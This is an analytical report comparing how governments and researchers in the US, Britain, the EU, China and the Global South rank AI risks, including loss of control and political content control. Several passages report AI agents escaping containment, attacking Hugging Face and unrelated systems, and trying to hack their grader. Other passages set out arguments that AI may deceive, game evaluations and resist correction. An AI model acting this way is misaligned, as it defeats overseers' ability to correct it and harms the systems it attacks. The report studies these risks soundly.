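# How AI risk priorities differ between countries: political order, superintelligence and the concerns of the Global South

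## What is compared, and how a country's risk priorities can be read

Most governments now accept that artificial intelligence (AI) carries serious risks, but they disagree about which to address first, as do researchers and citizens. Some want law and research to concentrate on future systems that people might be unable to control. Others worry more about how AI-generated text and images affect political stability, or about harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, lost work and dependence on a few foreign companies. The ranking matters because regulators have limited staff and money, and because states with different priorities may struggle to agree on common rules.

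News coverage often reduces the disagreement to one between a West that fears a rogue superintelligence and a China that fears disorder. A Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026) in September gave a mild version of this view. In it, American debate centres on whether the most capable models threaten humanity's existence, while Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, draws the contrast more harshly, saying that what the Chinese state calls AI safety is first of all control for political ends. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. These claims cannot all be right as they stand, and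 laws, standards, surveys and diplomatic records can help test them.

### The terms of the comparison

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It comes in degrees, and Apollo Research, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes deviation from bounded and strict loss of control. Loss of control does not require superintelligence. The Standard mentions that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their confines broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A sufficiently severe loss of control is one way this could happen.

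The people who rank these dangers highest are often called the safety community. They are the researchers, laboratory staff, funders and advocates, mostly in the United States and Britain, who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of their attention goes to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their vocabulary has spread well beyond this group. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had an advisory panel nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and Brazil. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, in the same category as ordinary unreliability and separate from malicious use and effects on the labour market.

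Content control covers state rules on what an AI system may write, show or recommend. In Chinese official usage, political security is the security of Communist Party rule and of the political system, including its ideology. Content control can be a means to political security, but a government can also restrict content for other reasons, such as protecting children, and can protect its rule in ways that don't involve chatbots.

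"Global South" is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America, much of Asia and the Pacific; some authors prefer "Global Majority". These countries differ greatly in wealth and technical capacity, but the term does reflect a real gap in access to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10 per cent. To a government in that position, exclusion from AI can itself look like a danger.

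### One Chinese word for safety and security

Anquan (安全) is the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers try to keep apart. As a rule of thumb, Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, suggests in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. A car that misreads the road because its sensors are poor has a safety problem, and a car that an intruder steers remotely has a security problem. Zhao points to the British government, which founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 to mark a shift towards national security and crime. The change disappears if both names are translated with anquan. Zhao would like Chinese engineers to use a separate word, anbao, for security.

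In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership, at a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called on the country to "establish an AI anquan supervision and regulation system". *Anquan* can mean "safety", which suggests inspectors who test whether models are dangerous, or "security", which could mean defence against hackers or against forbidden political content. The Party's own English version uses "safety". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, supports that translation because the clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on public security and disasters, while a different section deals with AI-generated content. He infers that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Later commentary was less consistent. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international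 relations, whereas an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on the safety of frontier models.

Official translators have no uniform practice for translating anquan. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it appears as "Safety" in the title and as "security" in the name of the issuing body, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses "AI Security" throughout its headings, although the text soon turns to Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking. English usage is also inconsistent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents how technical and policy writers use the two terms interchangeably, and notes that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined "safety" broadly enough to cover malicious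 use.

More precise terms would not fully resolve the difficulty. When a chatbot criticises the Communist Party, nobody has attacked the system, but a censor would say that its output has damaged its surroundings. Under Zhao's rule, content control is therefore a form of safety, and the real disagreement is about what counts as damage.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to infer what terms mean in official policy texts from the words that appear near them. They collected texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, and scored how much more often two terms appeared within the same fifteen-word window than chance would predict. A score of zero means no association, and one means that the terms always appear together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness"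 in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the corresponding term, anquan, was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24).

That fits the common contrast rather well, but the evidence is uneven. "Robustness" appears in only fifteen windows of the American collection, the number a single occurrence would produce, so the American result may rest on one sentence. The Chinese score is for a word that covers both safety and security, while the English scores are for "safety" alone. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts are not the same as enforcement, and they do not cover the Global South.

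### Who speaks for a country

The Reuters summary compares two different kinds of speaker, the participants in an American "debate" and Chinese "policymakers". Several of the Americans who warned about AI that month worked for AI companies. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger and Sam Altman, neither of whom speaks for the American government. Hubinger, a scientist at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted slower progress.

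The gap between countries narrows when scientists are compared with scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, whom Sheehan describes as the most respected computer scientist in China, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Chinese scientists also disagree with each other. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao called for research to shift urgently towards safety, while Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory, described AI with general human-level ability as a distant possibility.

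Chinese officials and state media also differ in what they say about AI risk, and a headline could present any one of their statements from the first half of September 2026 as "the Chinese view". Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, warned of frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote about the threat that advanced American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, dismissed American executives' calls for restraint as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman urged all countries to strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control", ETV Bharat reported.

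Sheehan finds that academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, whereas company executives tend to dominate the debate in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to years of work by such advisers, including Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. The standards committee TC260 writes many of China's AI standards under the guidance of the CAC, with help from universities and companies, so its documents are closer to official policy than a scientist's lecture but weaker than a regulation.

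Companies' priorities are harder to infer. Seventeen Chinese firms signed a safety pledge in December 2024, and some Western researchers took this as a sign that the firms shared their concern about catastrophe. Colville replies that ten of the seventeen also had input into a CAC standard that puts political content first, and he interprets the pledge in light of that. Surveys can record what the public fears, but not whether those fears guided a regulator.

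### Four steps from mention to enforcement

A four-step scale separates what governments talk about from what they act on. At the first step, a leader or an official document mentions a risk. At the second, the risk appears in voluntary guidance, usually with a suggested countermeasure. At the third, the law imposes a binding duty. At the fourth, officials enforce that duty by withholding permission, ordering changes, imposing fines or taking a product off the market.

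A government can mention a risk with little effort, and for reasons that have nothing to do with the risk. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at Britain's summit in November 2023. As Sheehan points out, the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had long worried about being excluded from international rule-making, which was reason enough to sign. Writing guidance takes more work, because its drafters must decide what to do about a danger. Imposing a binding duty takes still more, because companies have to pay to comply.

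One example is China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC issued in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, October 2025), Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the framework. These include politically sensitive content and loss of control, for which the countermeasures include "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But they write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, while privacy, discrimination and effects on labour have played a supplementary part.

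| Step | Politically sensitive content in China | Loss of control in China |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary guidance | Framework 2.0 | Framework 2.0 |
| Binding duty | CAC rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Emerging: a policy on AI agents of May 2026, and a mandatory standard in draft |
| Enforcement | Compulsory filing of models with the CAC before launch | No case in the account by The Standard |

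Counting mentions would therefore give the two risks equal weight, since each is an entry on the same list, while reading the binding rules would put political content far ahead. Counting mentions wrongly treats a list as a ranking. Even the order of entries is a poor guide. The CAC's testing standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, names 31 risks and starts with violations of "core socialist values", as Colville notes. The appendix on trustworthy AI in Framework 2.0 starts with human control over AI systems. Both documents come from the CAC or bodies close to it, yet ranking risks by their position in each would give opposite answers.

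Laws can also be a misleading guide to a country's priorities, because regulators find it easier to impose duties they can check. The CAC's standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for political content, updated monthly. There is no comparably simple test for loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of safety evaluation as immature in China and elsewhere. The absence of a duty may therefore reflect the lack of a test rather than a lack of concern. Voluntary guidance also carries different weight in different systems. Only four months after the first framework of 2024, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

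By the same scale, concern about superintelligence among Western researchers does not prove that Western governments have put it first. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law. In a country with no developer of frontier models, the lack of a law against losing control of one is weak evidence of that country's priorities.

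Three orderings stand out. Much of the safety community puts superintelligence first, because a failure might be irreversible. Several governments have put political order first, including China's in its binding rules. Many officials, scholars and activists in the Global South put present harms and dependence first. A single government can hold parts of all three. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* describes a speech in which Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, called AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He also asked that the technology serve the Global South and not become a "game for the rich". Meanwhile, China's regulator was finishing its standard on core socialist values.

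## The case for putting superintelligence first, and where Western governments stand

Many people who put superintelligence first accept that AI already helps fraudsters and leads to unfair treatment of some job applicants. They rank a future loss of control higher because they think it could come soon and that nobody could reverse it. Their argument depends on claims about how capable AI will become, what goals it will have, whether it will resist human control and whether a loss of control would be permanent, so refuting any one of these claims weakens the conclusion.

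### The argument and its weak points

*The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI capability has no ceiling at human level, and that systems as general as people would probably soon lead to superintelligence. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes how this could happen quickly. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. He argues that if AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano estimates several months to several years. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano thinks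 six months of such research could bring more algorithmic progress than the decade or so since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Some critics doubt that the feedback loop would run, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last and automated researchers would still compete for scarce computing power. Christiano concedes that the evidence is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to that report, raise a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from the power it has in the world, and expect businesses and governments to take decades to absorb AI. This is a good reply to forecasts of sudden economic upheaval, but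 it is less effective against Christiano, because his feedback loop could run inside a few AI companies before hospitals or banks adopt the technology.

The next claim is that nobody can yet verify the goals that training produces. In reinforcement learning, engineers score a model's behaviour and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, but they do not write a goal into the model. Two models can earn the same score when one has learned to do the task and the other has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. They may behave alike throughout training and differ only when circumstances change. Testing may not reveal the difference, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A goal that cannot be verified may still be a good one.

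That uncertainty matters because a system might resist correction. A system can pursue almost any long-term goal more successfully if it keeps running and has money, computing power and freedom of action, so it has a reason to avoid correction even if nobody trained it to value survival. Christiano argues that reinforcement learning could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and conceal what they are doing. Operators notice when a weak system does this and switch it off, but they might not be able to do so with a system that plans and deceives better than they do.

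Critics inside and outside the safety community focus on this step. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the risk seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology* but rejects the assumption that an AI system must pursue one narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. He thinks models pick up a more varied, human-like psychology from their training text. Those who hold the stronger view reply that they infer single-mindedness rather than assume it, because companies reward models for finishing long and difficult tasks, which favours persistence whatever personality the model displays. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on a model's goals and have companies limit its permissions, monitor its actions and secure the systems around it. Defenders of the stronger view reply that such controls work only as long as the people in charge can follow what the system does.

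Unlike most other dangers, losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible. Regulators made aviation safe by investigating crashes, but they could not learn in the same way from a system that prevents its own correction. Christiano expects that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment (matching a system's goals to human intentions), people will "permanently lose control of it", and that most could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now worries that automated research would leave engineers too little time to learn from the failures of weaker systems before an irreversible one.

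The last step of the argument compares dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of a danger multiplied by the size of the harm. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone means an expected 82 million deaths. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year and would take nearly seventy years to kill as many. Some philosophers would also count the generations that would never be born. On this reasoning, even a modest risk of extinction matters more than most harms from which societies can recover.

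The case for putting superintelligence first depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can derive that probability from past frequencies. *The Problem* cites two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI. He has said he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and on another occasion he put the existential threat above 50 per cent. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). He thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast as they could. These estimates come from well-informed people, but they differ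 too much to be treated as measurements.

Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, a government deciding where to spend money would also need to know how far the money would reduce the danger and what it could do about other harms. Regulating by probability can also allow a much higher risk over a year than the monthly limit suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that companies must incur less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. If the total risk stayed at that ceiling all year, it would reach about 11 per cent. A stronger reason to act early is that an existential catastrophe would be irreversible, whereas a government that ranks a recoverable harm too low can correct itself later. But many present harms are also irreversible for the people who suffer them, and some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away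 from those people.

### From a sentence in 2023 to a campaign in 2026

The view became a public movement in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that made the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no policy. More than 350 researchers and executives had signed it by its release. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Amodei says public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices dominated, and that by 2025 and 2026 the promise of AI was driving many political decisions instead.

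In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, including Hinton, Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and many thousands signed later. Scientists in China signed both statements.

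The campaign of 2026 came from inside the companies. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories should be able to pause together and verify that their rivals had stopped, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate pause. There were 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 names a few days later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan,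 who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

The press identified the signatories by employer, and the counts did not include nationality. Jack Clark came closest, writing that the statement had senior representation from "all the major Western AI labs". Those companies employ many people from other countries, so the statement is better evidence of what people in the profession think than of what Americans think.

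Two statements in September went further. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September, a day after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Christiano wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Days later Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now thought an extra year or two would be useful.

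Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

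People who put superintelligence first disagree sharply about the remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can continue safely, while keeping access to today's safe applications. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Wilkins asks why anyone who believes Christiano's estimates would work with an AI company. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it handles the situation well. Competition also limits what a single company can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories as unable to slow down unless others do too.

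Others suspect commercial motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions readers who dismiss Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of a share offering. Such motives are a good reason to want outside evaluators, but they don't show whether the danger is real. Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, gives similar warnings.

### What the escaped agents changed

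Until 2026, most evidence that AI systems might resist control came from theory and from experiments designed to look for it. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that models sometimes deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after seemingly innocuous training, but sceptics could object that this had happened in a laboratory. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 involved a real target. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

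The attempt on the grader matters most to the argument because the theory predicts that a system trained for high scores may learn to pursue the score itself, and the agents did something close to that in public view. Raj reports that Christiano regards such incidents as evidence that the risks are no longer merely theoretical. In his Toronto lecture, he said that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

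The breach is much weaker evidence for irreversibility. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people regained control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, but this is an extrapolation that depends on capability rising faster than defences. The cause of the breach also matters a good deal for deciding priorities, although Alberto considers it irrelevant whether the hacks reflect uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Ordinary security work could prevent a repetition if the main cause was careless containment, but stronger containment would only delay another breach if training gave the agents their disposition. Amodei's description points to both causes. Sceptics can no longer dismiss the claim about resistance as science fiction.

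### The American government has other priorities

The US federal government has not adopted the safety community's ranking. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Donald Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

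That did not remove people with wider concerns from the government. Christiano has worked at the centre, where he helped evaluate frontier models, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. But his opinions are not federal policy, and Trump has been openly hostile to similar ones. In September 2026, after the warnings by Coxon and others, Trump compared concern about AI to a "global warming scam". He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president", and warned that restrictions would help China. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, he wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!", which implies that the danger to avoid is losing the race.

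The administration has nevertheless regulated what some models may write. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of models, and its examples include critical race theory and "transgenderism". Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for its model's removal.

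This is content control, though much narrower than China's, because companies can still offer the public a different model and need no permission before launch. But a company may find it cheaper to maintain one model for everybody, which would extend the rule's influence beyond government offices. The order also describes diversity policy as an "existential threat to reliable AI", although the safety community usually uses "existential threat" to mean a danger to humanity's survival. In 2025 Trump's government imposed a binding duty on ideological content while it had none on loss of control. This is partly because a president can set the terms of federal purchases by order, whereas a general duty on AI developers would normally need an act of Congress.

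Some American states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Trump has tried to limit such state laws. An order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

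The incidents of 2026 moved federal policy, though mostly towards voluntary arrangements. In June, apparently in response to cybersecurity risks, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, he and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to track their models' alignment and prevent the models from hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The pact has no formal means of enforcement, so Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils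 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance again preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

On the four-step scale, the accord counts as voluntary guidance on loss of control. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating several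 AI companies under existing law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has cautioned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that shut out competitors.

The accord's name is easy to misunderstand because Trump, on the day he signed it, also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents, so far as the law permits. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. In official US usage, the term can now refer to an ordinary chatbot on a government website, so its frequency in federal documents does not show whether the government fears systems that exceed human ability.

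Congress may take a different course. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. The Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus on AI safety in the House of Representatives. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting a frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the process that Christiano and Amodei fear most.

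### Britain and the European Union

Britain gave the AI safety community its first intergovernmental forum when it held the Bletchley summit in 2023. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change.

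The evidence partly supports him. The institute provides part of the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues, which devotes a chapter to loss of control. But in his foreword to the report, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, writes of trust, adoption, prosperity and growth and does not mention loss of control. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had put no such bill before Parliament. Britain has invested in studying loss of control but has not yet imposed a general duty on developers to address it.

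The European Union came to the subject through product safety and fundamental rights. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's charter, including democracy and the rule of law. Legislators banned practices such as social scoring and set special duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. They added a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale and that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

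A model is presumed to belong in this tier if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The definition does not mention extinction or superintelligence, although the recitals, which explain the act's purpose, mention problems of control and alignment with human intent. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the 2023 extinction statement in a speech that September.

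In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act's duties still apply to it. The EU therefore has a binding duty that covers much of what the safety community fears. The same law also protects fundamental rights, and it does not rank superintelligence above discrimination.

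## The case for putting political order first: China's binding rules on AI content

China's content rules cover generative AI services open to the public, whereas Trump's order on "woke" AI covers only what federal agencies buy. The Chinese rules also address a very different danger from the one that worries Christiano and Amodei. Chinese regulators treat a chatbot as something close to a broadcaster, which could influence what hundreds of millions of people believe about their government. They hold the company that runs the chatbot responsible for what it produces.

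### The argument from stability

People who put political order first argue that a country cannot develop without social stability. Deng Xiaoping told President George H. W. Bush in February 1989 that stability was China's overriding need, and that without it the country would achieve nothing and lose what it had already gained. Chinese leaders have repeated the point since, often citing the Cultural Revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union. On this view, a government is responsible for what large numbers of people read and hear, much as it is responsible for the safety of their food.

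Chatbots make that task harder. Social media moderators can find and delete a post that many people have seen, but a language model gives different answers in millions of private conversations. A convincing rumour or a call to protest may therefore reach its reader before any official knows about it. A state that wants to control such answers has to act on the training data and the model itself before launch. Foreign models are a further worry because they learn political judgements from text that Chinese officials never supervised.

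The doctrine behind this ordering is "comprehensive national security", which Xi Jinping announced in April 2014. It extends national security beyond armies and borders to fields such as the economy, culture, society, information and ecology, and officials have since added data and AI. The National Security Law of 2015 calls the people's security the purpose, political security the root and economic security the foundation. Its definition of national security lists the state's political power first, ahead of sovereignty and the people's welfare. If political security is the root, a chatbot that weakens Party rule endangers everything that depends on that rule, including the state's capacity to deal with other AI risks.

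One objection is that South Korea and Taiwan kept growing richer after they gave up authoritarian rule and most censorship, so development does not always need this kind of stability. Defenders of the Chinese position usually reply that neither had to govern 1.4 billion people.

A more common criticism is that the rules protect the regime rather than the public. As evidence, China Media Project cites sample test questions that a key body behind China's generative AI standard helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a national security risk. All of these examples could embarrass the Party, though few would endanger an ordinary citizen.

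Officials reply that the interests of the Party and the people coincide. Since 2018 the constitution has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so they regard a campaign against the Party as an attack on the constitutional order. They also say that the state manages the internet according to law and for everyone's benefit. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the aims of the latest rules as protecting national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations.

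Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study of Chinese social media that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together for collective action. A defender can take this as evidence that the censors aim to prevent unrest, while a critic can answer that an organised public is the main thing that could remove the Party from power. Both interpretations fit the finding, but the two sides disagree about who may decide what endangers the public. Chinese citizens have no competitive national election or independent court in which to reject the Party's judgement.

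### From news feeds to artificial companions

China's internet regulator, the CAC, and three other bodies began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. Under their rules, which took effect in March 2022, providers must keep illegal content out of people's feeds, promote mainstream values in prominent places such as lists of trending topics, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the algorithm's type, its use and the provider's own assessment of it.

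Under later rules, the same test of influence determines who has to file. The EU bases its threshold on computing power, so a small model with a large audience may attract more scrutiny in China than in Europe.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. The term covers deepfakes and other text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. Providers must verify users' identities, check what users enter and what the system produces, and maintain a library of features for recognising illegal content. They must label material that could mislead the public, and nobody may use the tools to make fake news. The duties to assess and file carry over from the algorithm rules. App stores must check that their apps comply, so the rules have some force even against developers whom regulators never contact. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering access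 to ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the permits these rules required, as Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

Rules for chatbots followed a few weeks later. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. In practice, this mostly means that services must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. The same article requires companies to prevent discrimination and to respect privacy and intellectual property. Zou concludes in *Navigating China's regulatory approach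 to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the measures focus particularly on information content.

A company whose service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. Filing works as permission, because no model can launch legally without it. If the service later produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The company must also act against anyone who uses the service to break the law. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked.

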